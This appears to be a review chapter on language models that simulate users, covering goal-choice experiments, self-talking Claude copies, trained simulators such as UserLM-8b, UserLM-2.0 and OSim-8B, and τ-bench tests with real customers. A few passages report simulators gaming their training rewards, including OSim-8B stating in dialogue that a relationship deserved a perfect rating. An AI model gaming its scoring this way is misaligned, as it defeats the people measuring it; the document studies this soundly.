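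Molinaro and colleagues also ran a fishing game that tests how long a player sticks with a goal. The player fills a net with one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties the net. Switching is sometimes the better move because the offers change, but people tend to stick with a goal too long. Gemini and Qwen3 stuck with goals about as long as people did, GPT-5 stuck with them longer, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only ten of 40 games, and only once in each of those. If these tendencies carry over to conversation, the choice of model could determine whether a simulated airline customer ever drops a demand. Gemini may have matched people closely because the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

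### Inventing a way to pass the time

In the potion game, somebody else wrote the list of goals. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) had people make up their own. The study asked 176 people to imagine being in a living room and using the items on a list, such as pens and chairs, to pass the time. Each person invented at least three activities, each with a goal and a scoring system. Some of the rooms also contained another person, and the others contained a mannequin.

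The participants first filled in questionnaires about their values and thinking style. The values questionnaire placed them on two scales, from openness to change to conservation and from self-interest to concern for others. The other measured whether they thought more systematically or more intuitively. These traits partly predicted the activities people invented. Independent raters found the activities of people who were open to change more novel and more fun. Systematic thinkers invented more enjoyable activities in the sparser rooms, and intuitive thinkers did so in the fuller ones.

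GPT-4o did the same task under two conditions. In one it received only the instructions, and in the other it also received one participant's full psychological profile, including values and thinking style.

| Share of activities | People | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving several players, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |
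| Relaxation and household | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |

People suggested guessing games and pillow fights, and 83 per cent of those who had others in the room suggested at least one activity for more than one player. GPT-4o tended to suggest music, writing and other mental or artistic pursuits, which made up 74 per cent of its activities when it had a profile. Raters who did not know which activities came from the model judged that its activities needed more thought and less use of the arms and legs than people's, and found them more novel and slightly more fun.

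That last result suggests that simulated people should not be judged by how interesting their answers are. A judge who rewards interesting answers would prefer GPT-4o's activities to the human ones, although a good simulation of people in a living room would include a fair amount of tidying up and lying down. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings encourages the model to choose more interesting activities, because raters like engaging answers. They also attribute these choices to the model's lack of a body. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it covers only one model, which is now old.

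The profiles clearly failed to make the activities more social. Lu and colleagues also conclude that the model does not turn values into goals as people do, but their results support this less well. They report no test of whether GPT-4o's activities were more novel when the profile was high in openness, a pattern they found in people. A model could respond to someone's values in this way and still suggest too much music. The raters also compared all 575 human activities with only the model's first activity for each of 176 profiles, and first ideas may differ from later ones.

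### Agents without a task

Both experiments asked the model for a goal. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) instead told models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. It ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle the model could save notes to a memory or send a message to a human operator, and its final note became the input for the next cycle.

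The models were active in all 18 runs. In seven, including every run of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the model set itself a project. One o3 run began by reading up on ant colonies, came up with a "negative pheromone" that would warn ants off a path, and turned this into an algorithm. It then wrote a simulation, which it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, including all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, models philosophised about their own nature.

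This is good evidence that a model can produce a goal that nobody listed and pursue it for a while. The evidence that each model has its own characteristic goals is weaker. Szeider set the randomness of the models' output very low, so repeated runs of one model were likely to resemble each other. Szeider also told the model in the prompt that it was an autonomous agent designed for "continuous exploration" and that it existed in cycles, which strongly encourages it to think about what it is. Szeider did not test people for comparison. A person left alone with a notebook might well fall asleep or leave, which the models could not do.

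### Two assistants in conversation

In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar experiment in its system card for Claude 4, which describes the model's pre-release tests. It connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared on average 96 times per conversation. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations keep drifting into, and says that it did not train the model to do this.

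When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. Part of the strange behaviour therefore came from having to keep talking when they would otherwise have stopped. The same could happen in any simulation with a fixed number of turns.

The most common topic has changed with later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of a later Anthropic test, covers 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). The Opus 4 figure is lower than the one in the system card, which used a broader category. The most common topic was performativity for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5.

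Birhane and McGann argue that models with needs of their own would already be steering conversations. Some models do steer conversations when they have no other task, but this does not establish that they have needs, because habits acquired in training would have the same effect. The topics they steer toward change between versions, which suggests that training is the cause.

Other researchers have measured how much the speakers influence each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages landed in a region of their own, separate from those of other models. Ko and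 Geiping could then calculate how far a different partner pulled it away:

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Models A and B end up at a and b when each is paired with its own copy, and A ends up at m when paired with B. α is 0 if B has not pulled A towards B's region, and 1 if A has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged an α of 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, which fits Haiku's favourite topic in Anthropic's test. But α measures only part of the change, since the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner.

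Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often drifted from their assigned opinions towards neutral positions, as measured by a questionnaire they filled in after every turn. GPT models told to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it, while Grok 4.1 kept its position throughout. People also soften their opinions in discussion, and without human debates on the same topics, there is no way to tell which model's opinions changed at a human rate.

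Sometimes a speaker stops playing its role altogether. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. In one conversation, a hotel guest's agent started talking like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Such lapses occurred in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the type of purchase. On average, they happened around turn 7 or 8. Customer agents lapsed more often than seller agents, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because training data contain more examples of the business side.

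The usual measure of success, whether a conversation ended in a deal, would not have revealed the lapses, because the researchers looked for them only among the 93 per cent of conversations that did. More reasoning hardly reduced the lapses. Telling the customer agent that the hotel's revenue was not its concern didn't stop them in the models most prone to them either. Requiring every message to state the speaker's role reduced the rate to 9 per cent among the GPT and Claude models tested.

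Some role loss may come from the software around the model. In *SPASM* (2026), role loss was frequent when the program simply joined the earlier messages together, but human annotators found none when the program presented the same history differently. A developer whose simulated users start offering to help the assistant has reason to check how the program labels the transcript before attributing the problem to the model.

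### A model's own aims and its prediction of a person's

Most of these experiments recorded only the model's own choices, which are weak evidence of how well it can predict someone else's. These include the main potion and fishing games, the runs of GPT-4o with instructions only, Szeider's agents and the conversations between copies of Claude. The debates and negotiations assigned the models a side but did not ask them to predict what any real person would say.

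The student version of the potion game did require a prediction, and it provides the most direct evidence that models misjudge how people choose goals. Centaur's results are also evidence, because its developers trained it to predict human behavior, yet it switched potions far more often than people did. GPT-4o with a profile is harder to classify, because Lu and colleagues do not print the prompt, and a model that receives someone's questionnaire results may treat them as background instead of as a character to play. A stricter test would be to show a model the first part of a participant's game and ask it which potion that person chose next.

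The default still matters for user simulation, because a developer cannot specify everything. An intent may specify that the simulated customer wants to move a flight to Sunday, but not what to ask for if Sunday is full. The model then has to choose, and if instructions to act like a person affect it as little as they affected GPT-5 in the potion game, it will fall back on its default behavior.

One objection to these comparisons is that people in a laboratory don't choose their own goals either. Molinaro and colleagues wrote the list of potions, and Lu and colleagues told people to pass the time with at least three activities. The potion game therefore tests how people and models select a goal, not how they form one, though both chose from the same list. The human results also partly reflect the experience of being in a study. For example, someone who rotates through six potions may be curious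 about alchemy, or may be bored and waiting for the hour to end.

Real users of an assistant bring goals that aren't on any laboratory's list, and they can decide that a task isn't worth their time. Lu and colleagues excluded four of their original 180 participants for giving meaningless answers. Some of the four may have decided this about the study, and a simulation of how people behave would have to include them.

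## A model trained to write the user's side

If instructions barely change a model's default behaviour, a developer can instead try to change it by training the model on what users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model and released the result as UserLM-8b.

### Learning the user's turns

An assistant learns from example conversations by predicting the assistant's replies. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the user's messages. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates, including one template that accounted for 81,196 conversations, they trained on 343,951 conversations in English. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples: the opening, two follow-ups and the decision to stop. For the last,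 the model learns to write an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's final reply.

WildChat has no descriptions of what its users wanted, so GPT-4o read each whole conversation and summarised the user's goal. Naous and colleagues wrote three examples for it to follow. In one, a user asks whether an allergy drug causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. In the summary, the user wants information about losing weight and about the effect of certain drugs on it. The researchers deliberately kept the summaries vague, because a developer could not steer the simulator towards a task without giving it a goal, and a simulator given the complete goal would have little to do except repeat it.

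UserLM-8b therefore still follows the formula for a prompted simulator, π(uₜ | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ), with the summary as G. Training changes π to make the messages that real users wrote more probable. It started from the base version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant.

To check how well the model predicted real users' words, the researchers measured perplexity,

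PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each of the N tokens xᵢ. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4. The base model scored 40.9 and Llama's assistant version 36.3. This is good evidence that UserLM-8b learned how users write, but weaker evidence about their aims, because most of the tokens in a message are a matter of wording.

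### Ending, refusing and adding demands

Chat logs show when a user stopped writing, so researchers can compare when a simulator stops with when real users did. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) made this comparison for nine prompted models. Each model was given the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations, and had to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would not respond. The real user had stopped at that point in 1,239 of the conversations. The models wrote another message between 87.1 and 98.6 per cent of the time.

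Ivey and colleagues scored the predicted endings with F1, which combines the share of predicted endings that were real with the share of real endings that the model predicted. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with 0.55 for a coin toss and 0.60 for human annotators doing the same task. F1 favours frequent stopping, since a simulator that always left after the first reply would score about 0.77 on these conversations. But the models also stopped about equally often whether or not the real user had, a failure that F1's bias doesn't explain.

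Better prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 46, and the best and worst did not differ significantly in predicting endings. Base versions of three of the models were no better at simulating users overall. A base model seems to need training on users' turns before it has any advantage.

Naous and colleagues tested endings on PRISM and added three other tests that bear on agency. In the diversion test, the user asks a question such as who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments. The simulator passes if it sticks to the question. In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant asks the user for the answer. A simulator that supplies one has taken the assistant's role. Each of these two tests used 2,000 questions. For the third test, the researchers counted how often simulators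 added demands that were not in their intent during conversations about maths and programming tasks. The last row of the table gives an AI-text detector's average confidence that a person wrote the opening message.

| | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation (F1, out of 100) | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 | – |
| Refusing a diversion | 94.7% | 71.0% | 88.7% | – |
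| Staying in the user's role | 94.0% | 38.9% | 80.2% | – |
| Conversations with an added demand | 43.8% | 1.1% | 9.5% | – |
| Opening message looks human | 80.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

The gaps between UserLM-8b and GPT-4o are large, but the researchers have a human score for comparison only on wording. They treat higher scores as better in the diversion and role tests. However, some people would guess at an answer when they can see the options, and some would accept the assistant's suggestion, so a simulator that refused every diversion would be less humanlike than one that refused most of them.

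The tests also cover only part of agency. They measure whether a simulated user refuses a diversion, which is a short test of holding to a goal, and whether it adds a demand unprompted. None of them measures whether the user revises or drops a goal for a reason.

The added demands were mostly test cases (34 per cent), names for functions or variables (21 per cent) and limits on how to write the program (20 per cent). In one conversation, UserLM-8b generated a demand that the function be called "rabbit". Real programmers make such requests, often because the name has to fit the rest of their program. UserLM-8b had no larger program for the name to fit, so a demand like this may be closer to random variation than to a goal.

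### Why better assistants did not make better users

GPT-4o was the stronger of the two OpenAI assistants, yet GPT-4o-mini did better at ending conversations, refusing diversions and staying in role. Naous and colleagues attribute this to the different demands of the two roles. A user steers the conversation and needs to be somewhat stubborn, while an assistant supports the user and should adapt when the conversation drifts. GPT-4o's lapses in the role test fit this explanation, since it answered the question it was asked, as an assistant should. Assistants also have little need to learn how to end a chat, because the user normally does that.

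The evidence that better assistants make worse simulated users is mixed and comes from a few older models. Of two Llama assistants, the larger refused diversions more often than the smaller (78 against 55 per cent) but stayed in role less often (63 against 78 per cent). In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, which introduced UserLM-2.0, the strong assistant GPT-5.6-Sol passed as human more often than any of the five other prompted models, though in only 10.2 per cent of conversations. A safer conclusion is that skill as an assistant does not carry over to playing a user.

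Starting from a base model also mattered less than it first seemed. When Naous and colleagues trained a second simulator from Llama's assistant version, it was worse than the first at ending conversations (57.0 against 63.5) and looked less human, but it refused slightly more diversions and stayed in role slightly more often. UserLM-2.0 also started from an assistant model.

### What the fall to 57.4 per cent measures

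Naous and colleagues then used their simulator to test GPT-4o as an assistant. They ran ten conversations with each simulator on each of 65 tasks, which were maths word problems and short Python programs. GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent of the tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic because they think prompted users are so clear and cooperative that assistants look better than they are.

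No real users did these tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The results for the two kinds of task are a reason for doubt.

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: share of the information conveyed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Maths: tasks solved | 85% | 46% |
| Programming: share of the information conveyed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming: tasks solved | 70% | 63% |

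Judging by the averages, about a third of the tasks were maths problems, but they account for roughly 70 per cent of the fall. Every piece of information in these problems was needed to solve them. If a problem has five pieces and the simulator conveys each one independently, the whole problem would reach the assistant in 0.971⁵, or 86 per cent, of conversations with GPT-4o as the user, but in only 0.765⁵, or 26 per cent, with UserLM-8b. The omissions probably cluster in some conversations, which would explain why the assistant still solved 46 per cent. Even so, missing information could explain most of the fall in maths.

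The smaller fall in programming is better evidence for the researchers' view, because the two simulators conveyed similar amounts of information. UserLM-8b's more varied wording may have made the tasks harder. But the demands it added may also have contributed to the fall, since a program that met them could fail a check written for the original task.

The researchers also restricted UserLM-8b in this experiment, because its unfiltered messages were not good enough. They prevented it from ending the conversation, which removed one of its clearest advantages over GPT-4o. They also discarded any message of more than 25 words, since longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem and they wanted to study conversations in which the user doesn't. This limit partly imposed the gradual release of information, although a real student with a word problem might simply paste it in. The researchers describe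 these restrictions only for UserLM-8b.

Critics say lower scores like this may come from an error in the test. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, argue that when simulated users drift from their goal or leave out parts of it, evaluators wrongly blame the assistant. They gave prompted simulators 500 sets of booking instructions, such as trying several trains in order and taking a taxi if all are full. A script decided which bookings succeeded, and the assistant made very few errors, so almost every departure from the instructions came from the simulator.

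The result depended heavily on how the assistant worded its replies. One simulator completed 62.8 per cent of the tasks correctly when the assistant only named the booking that had succeeded or failed, and 92.8 per cent when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. In one task, the simulator gave up on a taxi after trying three of the five car models on its list with the less informative assistant, but with the other it went on to the fourth, which was available. The simulator was in effect using the assistant's replies as its memory. When Teja and colleagues had it keep its own record of what it had tried and reason about the next step, its average completion rate across five styles of reply rose from 80.0 to 93.5 per cent, and the style then made little difference.

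The experiment used prompted simulators, so it does not show what went wrong with UserLM-8b. People also forget things, and someone who has tried three taxis may well give up. An assistant that repeats the details may help real customers for the same reason it helped the simulator. Teja and colleagues count every departure from the instructions as a failure, but the instructions average about 929 words, far more than a customer would have in mind.

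The dispute lacks a figure for how often people leave out or abandon part of what they came for. If real users conveyed about three quarters of a maths problem and never supplied the rest, 57.4 per cent would be a fair estimate. If they conveyed nearly all of it, the simulator would account for most of the fall. Zhou and colleagues caution that an agent's success with a simulator shows only that it can handle that simulator, and the same caution applies to failure.

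### Rewarding both the task and the manner

Two of the researchers behind UserLM-8b later helped to develop UserLM-2.0, and in that work they accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that a simulator that omits requirements can make an assistant appear to fail. In their new tests, UserLM-8b conveyed only 64.2 per cent of its sub-goals, the separate things the user wanted from the conversation. UserLM-2.0 is meant to convey the whole task while still writing like a user.

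The developers first trained a model on users' messages as before, this time from 167,625 WildChat conversations. They then used reinforcement learning. The simulator holds whole conversations with an assistant, receives a score for each one, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. The score is

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's lines, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, classifies the conversation as probably real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is +0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 for ending it sooner, and 0 for never ending it. Paraphrasing the intent earns little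 because the simulator sees only a vague version of it, while the model that judges coverage has the detailed list.

Against a fixed discriminator, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The developers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The final model passed as human in 71.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 42.0 per cent for a version trained with no naturalness reward. Three other versions did worse than the one with no reward. The version trained against a fixed discriminator passed in 11.3 per cent of conversations, and the two that used an ordinary language model to judge naturalness passed in 14.0 and 24.5 per cent.

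The developers call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends, covers at least 80 per cent of the sub-goals and passes as human. They compared simulators on 2,000 intents, with four conversations per intent.

| | Sub-goals conveyed | Passes as human | Words per sub-goal (median) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 34 | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 59 | 46.2% |
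| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 54 | 27.8% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 120 | 14.1% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 204 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 83 | 6.7% |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. Some of the improvement came from the new round of training on users' messages, before reinforcement learning. UserLM-2.0 also revealed its goals more gradually than two assistants prompted to play the user, which made it more like real users. Real users conveyed about 56 per cent of their sub-goals in the first message, while the prompted assistants conveyed 70 to 77 per cent. Conveying more at the start makes the job easier for the assistant that replies.

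The trained model still needs far more words than people do to make a request, and it does much worse on complicated tasks. On tasks with seven sub-goals, 12.6 per cent of its conversations were valid, compared with 82 per cent of real ones.

The naturalness test is also lenient, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. The strictest detector is a discriminator trained to recognise one particular simulator. Reinforcement learning made the simulator more useful but easier for this discriminator to recognise. The average probability it gave the model's conversations of being real fell from 25.3 per cent to 9.4 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for real conversations.

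The developers compared simulated conversations with real ones but did not test whether an assistant solves as many tasks with UserLM-2.0 as it does with people, so their results do not settle the dispute over assistants' scores.

### Users who give up or change their minds

The reward discourages leaving early. If a user has four sub-goals and the conversation passes the quality and naturalness checks, conveying all four and then leaving earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. Conveying three and then leaving earns 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55, which is less than the 1.75 for conveying three and never leaving. The penalty is the same whether the assistant was excellent or useless, so the reward does not train the simulator to leave because of bad answers.

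The developers had a good reason for the penalty, since users who left before explaining the task were part of the problem they wanted to solve. They also argue that full coverage is realistic because real conversations are "always full enactments of the task intent". But the conversations fully enact the intents only because a language model extracted each intent from messages the user had already written.

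Suppose an airline customer wants to move a flight, choose a better seat and claim for a damaged bag, but closes the chat on hearing about a $60 fee. The log contains one request, so the extracted intent has one sub-goal, which the customer appears to have completed. Extracting intents from logs therefore makes people who gave up look as if they wanted less. UserLM-8b's intents have the same weakness because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the whole conversation.

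If a customer asks to change from Friday to Sunday and later decides to keep Friday, the summary may still list both wishes. A simulator given this intent would have the change of mind planned from the start, as in the earlier benchmarks that schedule changes of goal.

UserLM-2.0's developers also dropped every conversation with only one user message, because they wanted to simulate longer ones. The model therefore learned nothing from users who left after the first reply. In the sample that Ivey and colleagues used, 62 per cent of users did so. Many of them presumably had their answer, but others may have given up.

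UserLM-2.0 can still end a conversation early, and a developer could write an intent that tells it to. For some tests, the developer needs a user who stays, for instance to find out whether an assistant can piece together requirements from several messages. But UserLM-2.0 will probably underestimate how many customers an assistant will lose.

### Goals inferred from part of a conversation

One way to keep such users in the data is to describe each user's intent without seeing how the conversation ends. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 21.4 million interactions for *OdysSim* from 62 public datasets, including chatbot logs, Reddit threads and negotiations. Where a dataset had no description of the speaker, a language model wrote one covering the speaker's role, goal and style. It saw only the first 60 per cent of the turns, so the description could not reveal what happened later. If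 the airline customer drops the request near the end, the description still gives the original goal, and a model trained on the conversation can learn that people sometimes abandon their goals. The researchers do not report how often their simulated users do so, so it is unclear whether the model learned this.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 23 tasks, such as playing a character or predicting survey answers. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model, OSim-8B, averaged 64.6 on these tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 65.5, and on τ-bench it behaved more like real customers than UserLM-8b did. Like UserLM-2.0, the simulator learned to cheat. In one task, it raised its score by stating in the dialogue that the relationship between the characters deserved a perfect rating. In another, it lost points for each mistake, so it learned to give safe replies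 such as "I'm fine". The researchers had to add a cheating detector and change the scoring.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without giving it a preset goal. The model receives the conversation or post so far, usually with a profile of the user, and learns to describe the user's state of mind before writing the user's reply. The description covers beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and communication style. During training, a language model scores each part by how well it fits what the real user wrote next. Two people can reject a proposal in quite different words, and this scoring rewards the model more for predicting the rejection than for matching the wording. The goal can also change, because the model can infer a new one for every reply.

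In a study with 111 people, each participant answered a Reddit post and then compared their answer with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's answer the most similar in 41.4 per cent of cases, against 30.6 and 27.9 per cent for the two alternatives. Each answer was a single reply, so participants had no chance to change their goals.

The closest test of changing goals used WildChat conversations that included follow-ups, clarifications and changes of goal. HumanLM scored 6.08 out of 100 for matching what the user said next, compared with 5.83 for the best alternative and 2.47 for UserLM-8b. This was HumanLM's smallest relative gain across six datasets. Wu and colleagues do not report the changes of goal separately, so we can't tell from this score how well HumanLM anticipates them. The low score is also hard to interpret because each context has only one recorded reply, and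 another person in the same position might have wanted something else.

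## Customer-service agents tested by real and simulated customers

Simulated and real customers are easiest to compare when they bring the same problem to the same agent. Two research groups have done this with the customer-service test τ-bench, by having both people and language models play the customer and scoring the agent by the same rules.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each combines instructions for the customer, a database and a policy that the agent has to follow. In one retail task, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 and then finds that the card has only $1,131 left on it. The instructions tell the customer to ask whether a second card can pay the difference. If not, the customer asks about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching every item to its cheapest version, and finally about cancelling the whole order. To pass,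 the agent must leave the database in the expected state and also tell the customer any facts that the task requires.

The designers therefore choose both the customer's goal and what the customer will settle for. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that τ-bench's usual simulator ends the conversation only after reaching the goal in its instructions, so it never gives up on a refund because getting it is too much trouble.

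### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw a task's instructions beside a chat window, played the customer with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and typed a command to stop when the task seemed finished. They then rated the agent in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations and let the researchers measure how much groups of people differ. Thirty-one simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent. Developers had trained four of these, including UserLM-8b, to simulate users or to sound human.

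The researchers compared the customers' messages along four dimensions, mostly by counting words and patterns.

| Dimension | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, very short replies, dashes, repetition, talking like an agent |
| Information | Share of the customer's words in the first two messages; identifiers such as emails and order numbers |
| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions, pushback such as "are you sure?" |
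| Reaction to errors | Emotional words, accusations, changes of approach |

For each count, they scored the match between simulator and people with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H the human one. For example, 29.0 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7, where identical figures would score 100. The formula treats too much and too little alike. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3 per cent, and scores 66.7 for it. A simulator with half the human rate would also score 66.7. Anyone who wants to know whether a simulator is too passive or too active has to look at the rates themselves.

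The User-Sim Index averages the four dimensions with two further scores:

Index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − E) + R) / 6

E is the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people, measured separately for easier and harder tasks. R is how closely a model's survey answers match people's. The table shows four of the simulators and the human result, which comes from comparing the three groups of people with each other.

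| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

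DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models, 16.7 points below people. Only some of this large gap concerns agency. About two fifths of it comes from communication style, which includes features such as dashes, and nearly a quarter from the survey ratings. Clarification and reaction to errors, the two dimensions closest to initiative, account for about a fifth.

Newer and more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Although UserLM-8b was trained on users' messages, it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. All of these models are now old, and the study did not include UserLM-2.0.

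Another group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, has since tested whether the Carnegie Mellon index detects bad simulation. They took simulated users who were working with an agent on tasks such as web apps and documents, and altered their instructions to introduce ten faults. For example, they told some users to approve broken work and others to state all their requirements at the start. The behavioural part of the index did not reliably drop for any of the ten faults. When every user in a sample stated all their requirements at the start, a normal sample scored higher about 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Three rival sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults. The index may do better in customer service, which it was made for, because people there exchange order numbers and not design requirements. Still, a high score is weak evidence that a simulator has none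 of these faults.

### Front-loading and pushback

Front-loading means giving all the task information at the start instead of over several turns. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated customer who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date, whereas a real customer might only ask for help with a return "under Sarah". An agent given everything at once doesn't have to work out what is missing. Simulators front-load even though τ-bench's standard instructions are to reveal information gradually. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43 per cent of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32 per cent for people.

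That measure partly reflects how long the conversation lasts. If all messages are equally long, the first two contain 67 per cent of the words in a conversation with three customer messages and 25 per cent in one with eight. The researchers print a pair of conversations with these lengths, in which GPT-4o sends three messages and a person sends eight to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". After a failed login they tried a username, and when the agent asked which order it was, they wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, giving the name and ZIP code and explaining that it didn't remember the order number. It also specified a refund through PayPal. GPT-4o finished sooner because each later answer was complete and the agent found the order immediately,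 although its opening message didn't reveal much more than the person's.

Another pair of conversations shows the difference in pushback. The customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent brings up the wrong reservation. The person answered "No" when asked to confirm the changes, then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just described as a Seattle–Dallas trip. In the scheme that Whittaker and Stenton used for telephone calls, this command gives the customer control of the conversation, but GPT-4o used that control to help the agent proceed rather than to stop it, as the person did.

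The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples cannot show how common it is, and the counts give less clear evidence of it. People sometimes wrote things like "This is ridiculous", and simulators used less accusatory language overall. But on the 50-task subset, emotional words appeared in only 1.3 per cent of people's messages and the same percentage of GPT-5-mini's. The person with the wrong reservation used none. Real customers may express much of their annoyance through short, repeated refusals, which a list of emotional words will miss.

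### Whether simulated customers make the test easier

GPT-5.2 passed 63.6 per cent of the τ-bench tasks when people played the customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information and keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored lower with the four trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

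Prompted simulators can also make the test harder. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports agent success rates of 61 per cent with people, 40 per cent with a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B, and 39 per cent with one based on GPT-5.4 Mini. Leaving out failures caused by the user or the test environment raises these figures to 75, 53 and 66 per cent. Failures caused by a simulator garbling its task can therefore mask the effect of its cooperativeness on the overall success rate.

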